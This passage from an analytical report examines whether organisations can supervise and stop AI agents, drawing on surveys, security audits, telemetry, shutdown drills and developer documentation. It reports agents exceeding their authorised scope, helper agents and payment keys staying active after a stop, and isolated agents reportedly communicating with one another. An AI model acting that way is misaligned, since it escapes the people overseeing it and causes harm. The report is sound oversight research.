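Kiteworks also contradicts itself elsewhere. In its conclusion, it says that 61% of organisations rank data sovereignty as their biggest compliance challenge, but its chart shows only 40% placing it in their top three. In that chart, 61% is the figure for AI regulation. Kiteworks also reports that the least mature organisations use more platforms for exchanging data than the most mature, then later that they use fewer, and it recommends consolidating platforms both times.

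The figures on maturity and incidents conflict with Kiteworks' explanation of them. AI incidents affected 91% of the organisations with the lowest security scores and 34% of those with the highest. Yet Kiteworks says the low scorers document *fewer* incidents because they can't detect them.

### What the survey does support

Many large organisations that use AI lack a formal, documented way to terminate agents, if their managers answered accurately. The most favourable reading is that 35% of all respondents had a kill switch and all of those used AI. Even then, 45% of the AI users in the sample had no kill switch. Some of them could probably stop an agent by other means.

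The most useful result is that 23% of organisations with AI in production (about 68 of 294) had never tested whether they could terminate an agent. The margin of error would be about 5 points if the sample were random. Respondents had little reason to invent this failing, and whether a test took place is a matter of fact. A few may not have known about a colleague's test, which would make the figure too high, but others may have been too embarrassed to admit that there had been none, which would make it too low.

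The other 77% had not necessarily tested termination. If 53% of AI users had no kill switch, at least 30% of AI users had none but did not answer "never tested". They may have chosen "don't know", said that they had nothing to test, or tried an informal way of stopping an agent. Kiteworks also writes in its blog post that the 23% had never tested termination "end to end", a condition missing from the annual report. For example, a retailer that once pressed the stop button without checking the payment queue would have tested termination, but not end to end.

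The survey also contains some evidence that organisations can intervene. In the previous year, 22% of AI users had revised, rolled back or restricted at least one AI deployment because of data security concerns. Some of these changes may have taken weeks, and not all of them involved agents. Separately, 13% of organisations reported that an agent had exceeded its authorised scope. Kiteworks does not report how many of that 13% tried to stop the agent and failed, which it would need to do to support the claim that organisations cannot terminate a misbehaving agent.

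## What happened when self-assessed security was checked by outsiders?

Nobody has visited the companies in Kiteworks' surveys to find out whether their kill switches work. However, governments have asked American defence contractors and British government departments to rate their own cybersecurity controls, then sent outsiders to check. In both cases the outsiders found weaker security than claimed, but neither government seems to have published a figure for how much weaker.

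### How contractors score themselves

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many of these companies hold unclassified designs and technical data that the government still wants to protect. Since 2016 the department has required them to meet 110 security requirements from a federal standard, ranging from staff training to door locks.

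At first, contractors only had to declare that they complied or had a plan to. Since late 2020, they have also had to give the Department of Defense a score no more than three years old, according to the rule that established its certification scheme (Department of Defense, 2024).

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet. Secureframe's *DoD Assessment Methodology*, a vendor's guide, lists a five-point deduction for lacking multi-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity) for administrators and a one-point deduction for a lapse in basic security hygiene. The lowest possible score is −203. A firm that lacks multi-factor login for administrators, one three-point requirement and two one-point requirements would score 100.

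Contractors get almost no credit for partly meeting a requirement, according to slides from the department's assessment centre, DIBCAC (2020). If the bracket maker has closed 95 of its 100 unused accounts, an optimistic manager could easily call the requirement "met", but the firm should normally deduct as much from its score as one that has closed none.

The department assigns these scores a "low" level of confidence because, as the consultancy ITG explains, the contractor generates them itself. For a medium level, government assessors read the contractor's documents and interview its staff. For a high level, they visit and test the controls.

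### What the inspectors found

Between 2018 and 2023 the US Department of Defense's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, published five audits of how contractors protected controlled unclassified information. The Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises the results for 29 contractors. In four of the five audits, inspectors found contractors that did not enforce multi-factor login or strong passwords, and in four they found contractors that were slow to identify or fix known weaknesses in their systems. They consistently found that the officials in charge of the contracts had no process for verifying compliance.

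The summary counts the audits that found a problem, even if only one contractor out of ten had it, so readers can't work out what share of the 29 contractors lacked multi-factor login. The inspectors also tested only requirements they considered especially critical, and three of the five audits were published before contractors had to submit scores. The audits are good evidence that many contractors did not do what their contracts required, but they don't measure how much self-assessed scores overstated security.

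The Inspector General has also helped the Justice Department investigate five contractors suspected of lying about their security. All five were slow to deal with known weaknesses, which is unsurprising because investigators had picked them on suspicion. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim can owe three times the government's losses, plus up to $27,018 per claim.

DIBCAC's own assessments provide better numbers, although they come second-hand. Smithers' *Top Ten CMMC Controls Not Met*, which promotes a vendor's webinar, reports that DIBCAC made 117 high-level assessments between 2019 and 2022 and recorded 883 failures. That is about 7.5 per contractor. If every assessment covered all 110 requirements, contractors passed 93% of the 12,870 checks.

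A contractor that fails even one requirement is non-compliant, so assessments with a 93% pass rate could also show that nearly all contractors broke the rules.

### Where does the 75% figure come from?

Writers on defence contracting often repeat that about 75% of self-assessments were wrong when the government checked them. The figure appears to have no published official source.

The closest evidence is a remark by John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which runs DIBCAC. In PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, a summary of a panel discussion, Ellis refers to "only 25%" of the companies the agency had assessed. If he meant that only 25% met every requirement, the other 75% missed at least one, but they could include contractors that had scored themselves honestly. A company that gave itself 80 points and had a plan to fix the rest would be among the 75% even if the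 assessors also gave it 80.

In a press release, HCRS (2023), which offers compliance help, makes a narrower claim and credits it to another vendor, FutureFeed. It says that 75% of audited contractors that had claimed to meet *all* the requirements were wrong. But the headline offers help to the 75% of government contractors that are not compliant, which applies the figure to thousands of companies that nobody had audited.

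Even an accurate figure for the audited companies would not apply to the rest. The Department of Defense says DIBCAC chooses which companies to assess partly by the importance of their programmes, the threats they face and their past incidents. These companies may have better security than most because they are large and experienced, or worse security because an incident led to their selection.

The 75% would also be a poor measure of how inaccurate the self-assessments were, because a contractor that described one of the 110 requirements incorrectly would count as just as wrong as one that invented all 110 answers. To show how much contractors inflated their scores, the department would need to publish those scores beside the government's scores for the same companies, which it does not seem to have done.

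### Certification, and its suspension

In 2019 the department announced that it would move away from self-attestation. GAO traces the decision to the Inspector General's audit of ten contractors, published that July. The resulting Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took effect in December 2024 after a long revision. Contractors with the least sensitive information would still assess themselves. Many of those with more sensitive information would have to hire a private assessor every three years, and the government would assess those on its highest-priority programmes.

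The department turned to private assessors because it could not inspect everyone itself. By October 2024 DIBCAC had assessed 357 organisations, while the department estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies would need outside certification. It expected private assessors to complete 135 certifications in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not documented what it would do if there were too few assessors.

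On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the phase that would have made outside assessments a general requirement from 10 November. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports that the department wanted to consider the effect on small businesses and whether the scheme was an undue burden. The department announced a 60-day review and left the self-assessment rules in force.

The Cyber AB, which oversees the private assessors, objected that the department has "empirical evidence" that self-assessment does not work, even with the threat of prosecution. The Cyber AB is not a neutral party, because it would lose much of its purpose without outside assessments. The Inspector General's audits support part of the Cyber AB's argument by showing that self-assessment failed to secure full compliance, but they do not show that outside certification would have done better.

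### Record scores and falling confidence

Two months before the suspension, Merrill Research surveyed 302 defence contractors for CyberSheath, a firm that advises contractors on compliance. The table combines results from Cybersecurity Dive (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026).

| Year | Average self-assessed score | Extremely or very confident that the score was accurate |
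|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

Contractors' average scores rose by 63 points in two years, to a record high. Over the same period, the share of contractors with high confidence in their scores fell by 29 percentage points, mostly in the last year.

The contractors answered in May, before the Pentagon's pause, so the pause can't have caused these doubts, although Infosecurity Magazine introduces them as following it. A likelier cause is the outside assessments due in November, which gave contractors a reason to look at their own evidence more carefully. It is also easier to be sure of a bad score than a good one, because a contractor that reports −12 admits to many failings and has little to exaggerate, while one that reports 100 has to be right about nearly everything.

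Neither trend shows whether the scores became more accurate, because nobody in the study checked them. If contractors were overrating themselves all along, the 94% in 2024 was more worrying than the 65%, which is more realistic.

Contractors had some reason to doubt their scores. The scale runs from −203 to 110, so an average of +51 means that they claimed about 81% of the 313 available points. Yet in the same survey only 63% reported having multi-factor login, 48% secure backups and 44% a programme for managing known weaknesses. These practices don't correspond exactly to the 110 requirements, and contractors may neglect them more than others. Still, if contractors claimed 81% of the points, more of them should probably have reported having such basic measures.

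Even if accurate, a score of +51 is well short of a pass. Under the certification rules, a contractor needs at least 80% of the top score, or 88 points, for a conditional certificate, and must then fix the remaining failings within 180 days. Only 1% of contractors in the survey thought they were fully ready.

Some contractors had already gone through an outside assessment, either voluntarily or to get ahead of the deadline. Only 63% of them passed at the first attempt, although, according to MeriTalk, 97% had used a service provider or adviser to prepare. Contractors that put off their assessment might do worse, but the survey can't show this.

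(Press reports of the study contain some slips. Cybersecurity Dive gives the contractors' annual revenue as between $500,000 and $1 million, while Infosecurity Magazine puts the average compliance budget at $155,204. Together, these would mean that a typical contractor spent between 16% and 31% of its revenue on complying with one set of rules, and 53% of contractors called their budgets "just right". The revenue range is almost certainly wrong.)

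### Confidence and knowledge

Kiteworks, the source of the 60% kill-switch figure, sponsored another survey of defence contractors in the second half of July. Of the 273 organisations surveyed, 96% were confident that their self-assessed score would hold up under review (Kiteworks, 2026), compared with 65% in CyberSheath's survey two months earlier.

The two percentages may be compatible. CyberSheath counted only contractors that were extremely or very confident, and Kiteworks probably also counted those that were somewhat confident.

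Unlike most sponsors, Kiteworks tested what respondents knew. It asked how well they understood the July suspension and then gave them a factual test scored out of 4. MeriTalk (2026) reports that those who called themselves "very confident" averaged 2.48, the same as those who were "somewhat confident". Of all respondents, 48% did not know that they still had to assess themselves during the suspension.

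On this subject, strong confidence was no better a sign of knowledge than moderate confidence. But the test concerned a policy that the department had announced only days earlier, and contractors might be better at judging what they know about their own computers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* (2026) provides slight evidence of this. Among contractors with the weakest compliance, 80% were confident in their score, which is high but below the 96% for the whole sample.

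The same survey found that only 60% of contractors had a current score on file with the government. At least 36% (96 minus 60) must therefore have been confident in a score they had not submitted or had let expire. This comparison is more useful than Kiteworks' headline, which contrasts the 96% with the 29% that had both a current score and a government-authorised cloud platform. Contractors that keep the protected information on their own computers may not need such a platform. Kiteworks says in *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* that it built its platform for "this exact problem".

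Some of the other answers look too good. The Kiteworks survey closed 18 days after the suspension, and 92% of contractors said they had already carried out a legal or compliance review. Many may have only asked a lawyer what the announcement meant. But 84% were also worried about prosecution for inaccurate scores, and people with that worry may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they have done nothing about it.

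### British government departments

The British case is smaller, but it allows a direct comparison that the American one does not, because reviewers checked the systems that departments had just assessed and used the same standard.

Until 2023, UK government departments filled in an annual "health check" on whether they met minimum security standards, and nobody outside checked their answers. The Government Security Group, the Cabinet Office unit in charge of government security, used these answers to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the standards in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) calls the data behind this estimate limited and subjective.

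In April 2023 the group introduced a scheme called GovAssure. A department describes its work and the threats it faces, then picks the critical IT systems to assess. It rates each system against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre and collects evidence for the ratings. An independent assessor reviews the ratings and the evidence, and the department agrees a plan to fix what is wrong.

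In the first year, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them. The group required a review for systems that belonged to the main departments or supported critical national infrastructure, so the 14 unreviewed systems were not a random sample of the 72.

The National Audit Office found that departments "largely overestimated" their resilience, particularly the least resilient ones. Many were poor at basic controls, such as tracking their equipment and software, monitoring their systems for attacks and planning how to respond to them. The Government Security Group told ministers that the risk was "extremely high".

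### What officials conceded

In March 2025 MPs on the Public Accounts Committee questioned four senior officials about these results. According to the hearing transcript, *Government Cyber Resilience* (2025), the officials had expected some gap between departments' own ratings and the reviewers', but not such a large one. Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, said, "We were probably unrealistic in relying on self-assessment."

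Bella Powell, the government's cyber director, told the hearing that resilience was substantially lower than the old health checks had suggested, but that GovAssure applied a higher standard. Some of the apparent decline must therefore come from the change of standard. The gap between the two GovAssure ratings is much better evidence, because both used the same standard.

Powell also said that organisations with higher scores from the reviewers were better at assessing themselves. This is plausible because people who understand security should be better at noticing its absence, but part of the pattern could be a statistical effect. Suppose two systems both deserve 60 out of 100, and both departments rate them at 60. If the reviewers happen to give one system 50 and the other 70, the first department will seem to have overrated its system by 10 points and the second to have underrated its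 system by 10. Random differences between reviewers would make weak organisations look worse at self-assessment than they are, but would not explain why departments overestimated their security on the whole.

The reviewers may also have been too harsh in places. They judged each system from the evidence the department supplied, so a working control that nobody had documented could lose marks. The National Audit Office does not report the average gap, which would have helped readers judge how much this matters.

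### The systems nobody checked

GovAssure covered only a small share of the government's critical systems, and the Government Security Group has not tried to count them. Powell told MPs that checking them all would be disproportionate, because the staff who gather evidence often also fix security faults.

GovAssure also left out legacy systems, which are outdated and often easier to attack. For these systems, the government still relied on departments' own answers. By January 2025 departments had reported 319 of them and rated almost a quarter as high-risk. Joanna Davinson, then the interim chief digital officer, agreed with an MP that this reliance on self-reporting was a compromise. She also said that about 15% of the organisations in a government review could not say what legacy systems they had.

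By 2025 the scheme also allowed a lighter check. The 2025/26 timetable in the Government Security Group's *GovAssure newsletters and announcements* (2026) says the review stage can be either an independent review or a peer review. A peer from another department may be less strict than a paid outsider, or may know better where departments tend to cut corners.

### Insurance forms and payment cards

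Applications for cyber insurance resemble survey questionnaires, but an applicant can lose its cover over a wrong answer. In July 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed on its application to use multi-factor login for important access, when it used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so the court never ruled on what the company had known.

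The manufacturer did have multi-factor login, so whoever filled in the form may have thought "yes" was the right answer. We can't tell from this case how common such mistakes are, because insurers have the strongest reason to investigate an application after a large claim. Companies that made the same error but weren't attacked are seldom discovered.

Data from the payment card industry suggest that companies often let security controls lapse after an outside audit. Companies that handle card payments must meet the industry's security standard, and the largest need a yearly audit. Verizon, which sells these assessments, reported in 2020 that only 27.9% of organisations fully complied at an interim check in 2019, down from 55.4% in 2016. As with the defence contractors, one failed requirement is enough to miss full compliance, so the figures exaggerate how bad security was.

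### Who checks the assessors?

The quality of an outside check depends on who carries it out. The Cyber AB, under a contract with the Defense Department, must authorise private companies before they can certify American defence contractors. Each company must meet 12 requirements, such as passing a background check, carrying insurance and having certified staff.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 authorised companies. The authorities had properly enforced 10 of the 12 requirements. But The Cyber AB had authorised two companies without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct for them, and four without verifying that the person in charge of quality control was certified. For all 11, it had not adequately verified that the company employed or contracted both a certified assessor and a certified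 quality lead.

The Inspector General blamed the department for having no process to check The Cyber AB's work. Of the Inspector General's ten recommendations, five remained unresolved after the department responded. The government had created the scheme because it could not rely on contractors' self-assessments, but the scheme did not thoroughly check whether its own assessors were qualified.

The audit did not find that any of the 11 companies was incompetent or had wrongly certified a contractor. A missing signature may be harmless, but an unverified quality lead is more serious because that person is supposed to catch an assessment team's mistakes.

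The assessors also have an incentive to pass their clients, which proper paperwork would not remove. Contractors choose and pay their own assessor from an online marketplace, and an assessor known for failing clients might attract fewer of them. The British scheme has a related weakness because departments choose which of their systems to put forward.

### What carries over to AI agents

Surveys about AI agents probably overstate control too. Contractors and departments checked their systems against each requirement, and departments had to attach evidence, yet outsiders still found their controls weaker than required. Managers who answer a survey about agents usually do so from memory, in a few minutes, so there is little reason to expect their answers to be more accurate.

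The British case also shows that a gloomy self-assessment can still be too optimistic. Departments' own answers suggested that only a quarter of them met the minimum standards, and the real position was worse. So when 60% of organisations say they have no kill switch, the other 40% may not all have one that works, and those that admit to this weakness may still be describing their other controls inaccurately.

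How large the error is for agents remains unknown, and neither government has published an average gap that anyone could borrow.

Other lessons apply less well to AI agents, first because there is no generally accepted list of requirements for them. A contractor and an assessor may disagree about whether the contractor has closed its unused accounts, but both are working from the same written requirement. One assessor might pass the retailer because its refund agent has a stop button, while another might fail it because queued refunds still go out after someone presses it. Until assessors agree on what to check, the retailer's answer could differ from an assessor's because they use different definitions, rather than because the retailer overestimated its control.

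Agents also change faster than most of the systems in these cases. A defence contractor's score can be up to three years old, but in a single week the retailer could move its refund agent to a new model, raise its limit and connect it to the voucher system. A successful test from the week before might then no longer be much use. A daily cap inside the payment system works the same way whichever model the agent uses, so a check on the cap would stay useful for longer than a check on how the agent responds to a stop command.

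The biggest difference between the contractors' self-assessments and anonymous surveys about AI agents is in the consequences of answering. Contractors could lose work if they admitted too many failings, and could face prosecution if they hid them. Anonymous respondents face neither risk, which removes one strong motive to exaggerate, so their answers could be more candid than contractors' scores. They also have less reason to be careful. A manager with nothing at stake is unlikely to ask the IT department whether an agent's stop button also cancels the payment queue. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and anonymity makes it harder to find out, because the government can't send an assessor to an unnamed company as it can to a contractor that reported 100 points.

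## What can be measured without asking anyone?

There are several ways to check whether a retailer can stop its refund agent besides asking a manager. The payment system keeps telemetry, which is an automatic record of what systems and users did. Staff can hold a shutdown drill, a timed exercise in which they stop the running agent and check that it has stopped. An outside auditor can inspect the controls, and anyone can read what the agent's developer has published about them.

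The table shows which of the seven conditions for stopping an agent each source could reveal, and the main cost of each.

| Condition | Telemetry | Shutdown drill | Outside audit | Public documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on duty has the authority | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A mechanism exists | Only if somebody has used it | Yes | Yes | If the developer describes it |
| Someone or something notices the problem | Partly, from alerts | Only in an unannounced drill | Partly | Only whether monitoring features exist |
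| The stop comes before the harm | For past incidents | Gives the time but not the harm | For past incidents | No |
| The stop reaches every agent | Only agents that leave records | Only agents in the drill | If the auditor looks for others | Rarely |
| Queued actions and access rights end | If the records cover the payment system | Yes | If the auditor tests this | Rarely |
| Staff have tested the stop | If they logged the test | Yes | From records of earlier tests | Rarely |
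| Main cost | Building and storing the logs | Staff time and an interruption | Fees and access to private systems | Experts' reading time |

### What telemetry shows about supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from the company's own AI products. One covers sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as telling a payment system to refund £40. Anthropic defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, so a chatbot that looks up one order could qualify.

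In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Experienced users would therefore appear to supervise less in a survey about approving actions, but more in one about intervening.

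Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. These users are also an unusual group. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

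The interruptions show that users have a working way to pause the agent, but not that they could stop it in an emergency. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works in one turn. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in the autumn and more than 45 minutes by early January, then became somewhat shorter. The user may have been watching throughout, so a long turn isn't necessarily unsupervised.

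Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls from customers' software appeared to involve a human in some way. It calls its estimates of human involvement upper bounds because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes detected a human where there was none. But the true figure could also be higher than 73%, because Anthropic could not see reviews that happened later in a customer's own systems. If the retailer's supervisor approves refunds in the payment software, for example, Anthropic's records may show an agent acting alone.

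The 73% is a share of calls, not organisations, so a coding agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times. Software engineering produced nearly half of the calls. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

The model's developer cannot easily observe some of the conditions for stopping an agent. Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session, so it could not tell whether a helper agent kept working after the main one stopped. The retailer could learn more from its own payment log, which would show every refund sent after someone pressed the stop button.

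### How often people approve requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or prompts behind these figures, or the period they cover.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether people read the requests, because if 3% of requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click through without reading, and it may be right. Planting known errors among the requests, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, is a better test of attention.

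In one such test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding exercise. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

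Those testers were all humans in the loop, and 86% of them let the dangerous command through. Developers working on their own files might be more careful, since the testers had no real project to lose. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more attentive. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why automated checks would replace manual approval as the default on several of its plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

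The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Approval rates from before and after the August change of default may also not be comparable. If manual approvals fall this winter, the cause could be Anthropic's new default rather than users' decisions, just as a new question can change the results of a survey.

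In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automated checks. But Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, so the percentages don't describe sessions in general. People who chose automated checks may also have given the agent different work.

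### Salt Security's customers

Salt Security publishes records from its customers alongside its survey. The records cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Components that use MCP appeared in 16.7% of customer environments in January 2026 and 21.6% in August.

In the survey, 32.9% of respondents said their organisation had found an unauthorised, unknown or badly configured MCP server in the past year. That is higher than the share of Salt's customers with any MCP connection, but the two figures may not conflict. The customers and the respondents may be different organisations. The survey also covers a whole year, so it would include a server found and removed on the same day. A respondent could also have meant a server on a programmer's laptop, which Salt's software might never detect. To measure how much respondents overstate, Salt would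 need to match each answer with records from the same company.

The increase from January to August might not mean that existing customers adopted MCP. Suppose Salt had 1,000 customers in January, 167 of them with MCP components. If it then signed up 100 more, 71 of whom had such components, the share would be

(167 + 71) / 1,100 ≈ 21.6%

without any change at the original 1,000. Salt's summary doesn't give the number of customers or follow a fixed group of them. Adoption probably did grow, but these two percentages cannot show by how much.

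Like the Orca customers whose records Woo analysed, Salt's customers are a selected sample. They have bought software to protect the connections between programs, so they probably have more of those connections than a typical company and worry more about them. A later analysis by Anthropic covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, far more than any practitioner survey, but its sample was also selected, because everyone in it had chosen Claude Code.

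Vendors' records differ on how widely the same technology is used. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. A company has MCP if even one of its developers does, so the share of companies should normally be higher than the share of developers. Salt's figure for companies, 21.6%, is much lower, probably because Snyk looked at developers' tools and Salt looked elsewhere in its customers' systems, though the two vendors may also have very different customers.

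A sponsor can still influence the headline when a report uses automatic records. Nightfall AI's *Nightfall Report* (2026) stresses that it analysed 88.9 million MCP events instead of survey answers. Nightfall sells data security, and its headline is that half of companies' MCP traffic "goes unseen". A few busy agents could also produce most of the events, so the total is weak evidence about the typical company.

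### A shutdown drill from start to finish

A drill tests whether the company can stop an agent. It should use a live agent, because a copy in a test environment may have different queues and payment keys. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should choose it, preferably at random from the company's list, since a manager might offer the agent she trusts most. The company should decide beforehand what counts as success, such as payments ending within five minutes of the order to stop.

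Suppose the retailer's refund agent is chosen for the drill. The drill leader tells it to send 300 one-penny refunds to accounts that the retailer owns, and to start a helper agent to write a confirmation for each. The retailer can lose at most £3. While the refunds are going out, the leader phones the supervisor on duty, orders a stop and starts timing.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The leader orders the stop |
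| 14:04 | The supervisor finds the button and presses it |
| 14:05 | The agent takes no new cases, and the dashboard shows "stopped" |
| 14:23 | The last queued refund leaves the payment system |
| 14:30 | The helper agent is still writing confirmations |
| 14:35 | A one-penny test refund with the agent's payment key goes through |

Someone watching only the dashboard would report a stop in five minutes. But the payment log shows that refunds continued for 23 minutes, and the checks at 14:30 and 14:35 show that the helper agent was still running and the payment key still worked after the stop. The retailer has therefore failed the drill. The leader now has to end the helper, cancel the key and look for any other programs the agent started. Another check the next morning is worthwhile, because a scheduled job could restart the agent overnight. The retailer should run the drill again once it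 has fixed these faults.

The drill takes a few hours of staff time and delays refunds to real customers while the agent is off. A company could reduce the delay by choosing a quiet afternoon with the whole team present, but it would learn little about how the team would respond on a Saturday night. Warning the staff also makes the drill less informative, because the supervisor then only has to press the button. If the drill is unannounced, the leader can wait to see whether 300 tiny refunds set off an alert before ordering the stop.

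One successful drill is weak evidence. If a company holds *n* drills under the same conditions and all of them succeed, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a company runs ten drills to stop an agent and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 successes, it could still be almost 10%. Drills also test the stop on an agent that is behaving normally. An agent that has gone wrong may have started programs or obtained logins that nobody thinks to check. Drills also leave out any agents missing from the company's list.

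Disaster-recovery tests are a useful model. In a full test, staff switch off a system, restore it from a backup and compare the time taken with a preset target. In simpler versions, staff only talk through the procedure, which can show that nobody has the authority to act but not that a payment key still works.

Success is easier to confirm in a recovery test than in a shutdown drill. Customers can use the retailer's website again once it is restored, but after stopping an agent, staff have to establish that nothing is still running, and they will miss anything they don't look for. Many companies also have software that automatically restarts a program when it fails, which helps recovery but could bring back an agent that somebody had deliberately stopped.

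### Auditors for AI companies

An outside auditor can in principle check more of the conditions than anyone else, by reading staff rotas, searching for unlisted agents and watching a drill. In practice, what the auditor checks depends on the terms of the audit, which the company being audited often helps to set.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for introducing internal controls, including ones to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They promised minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before the standards exist.

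The deadlines apply to a September agreement that Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31.

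What the public will learn is also uncertain. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the negotiations said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals. Another person told Reuters that information the companies consider secret can also matter for judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

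Both companies gave Reuters a more favourable account, which Stan (2026) summarises in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knows choose their methods and decide what to publish, but that new evaluators need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts. If they do, readers learn that something is missing, but not whether it was a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

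The Reuters report relied on anonymous sources and the terms under negotiation were still changing, so the final terms may be better. But a company's right to approve reports could skew published audits as selective release skews surveys. If ten evaluators examine a stop mechanism and the company approves only the seven favourable reports, the published findings could all be accurate and still give a wrong overall picture.

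Auditors also need suitable methods. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. Auditors' qualifications need checking too, as the faults in authorising assessors for American defence contractors showed.

An outside investigation can find facts that no questionnaire would have covered. In August 2026, METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating with one another.

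The White House commitments concern companies that develop AI, not the much larger number that use it. An auditor at OpenAI or Anthropic could find out whether a model stops work when told to, but would never see the software that determines whether 300 refunds then leave the retailer's payment queue.

### What developers publish about their agents

Public documents are the easiest source for outsiders to use, since reading them requires no permission. The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 widely used products as of 31 December 2025. Seven experts recorded 45 facts about each product, and another expert reviewed every entry. The experts read documentation and tried some demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved.

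The experts found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about testing by third parties. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that 13 agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and that only four of these had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. (The paper is not entirely consistent on this point. It credits four products with a safety report specific to the agent in one place and two in another.)

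Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others that could work autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). The remaining six fall into neither group. A missing description does not prove that the feature is missing, and the index distinguishes "none found" from "none". These figures therefore do not show that a third of leading agents have no stop button. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

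A documented stop may also be too crude to use. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If the retailer's platform worked this way, halting the refunds would also shut down the agent that answers questions about deliveries, so a supervisor might hesitate for several expensive minutes.

Documents can become outdated quickly, as happened when Claude Code's approval settings changed in August. They also describe products, whereas surveys cover the organisations that use them. HubSpot's platform requires human approval of an agent's actions by default, but customers can turn that off, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. The retailer's manager can learn from the documentation that she has this choice, but somebody would need HubSpot's telemetry or the customers' own settings to find out how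 many companies have switched approval off.

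## How should a better survey of agent control be designed?

A better survey could combine a questionnaire with a limited number of shutdown drills, since nobody could hold a drill at every company in a country. About 1,000 randomly chosen firms would each answer detailed questions about one agent. Of those firms, 200 would also hold a drill, and the researchers would use the results to correct the answers.

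### Choosing the firms

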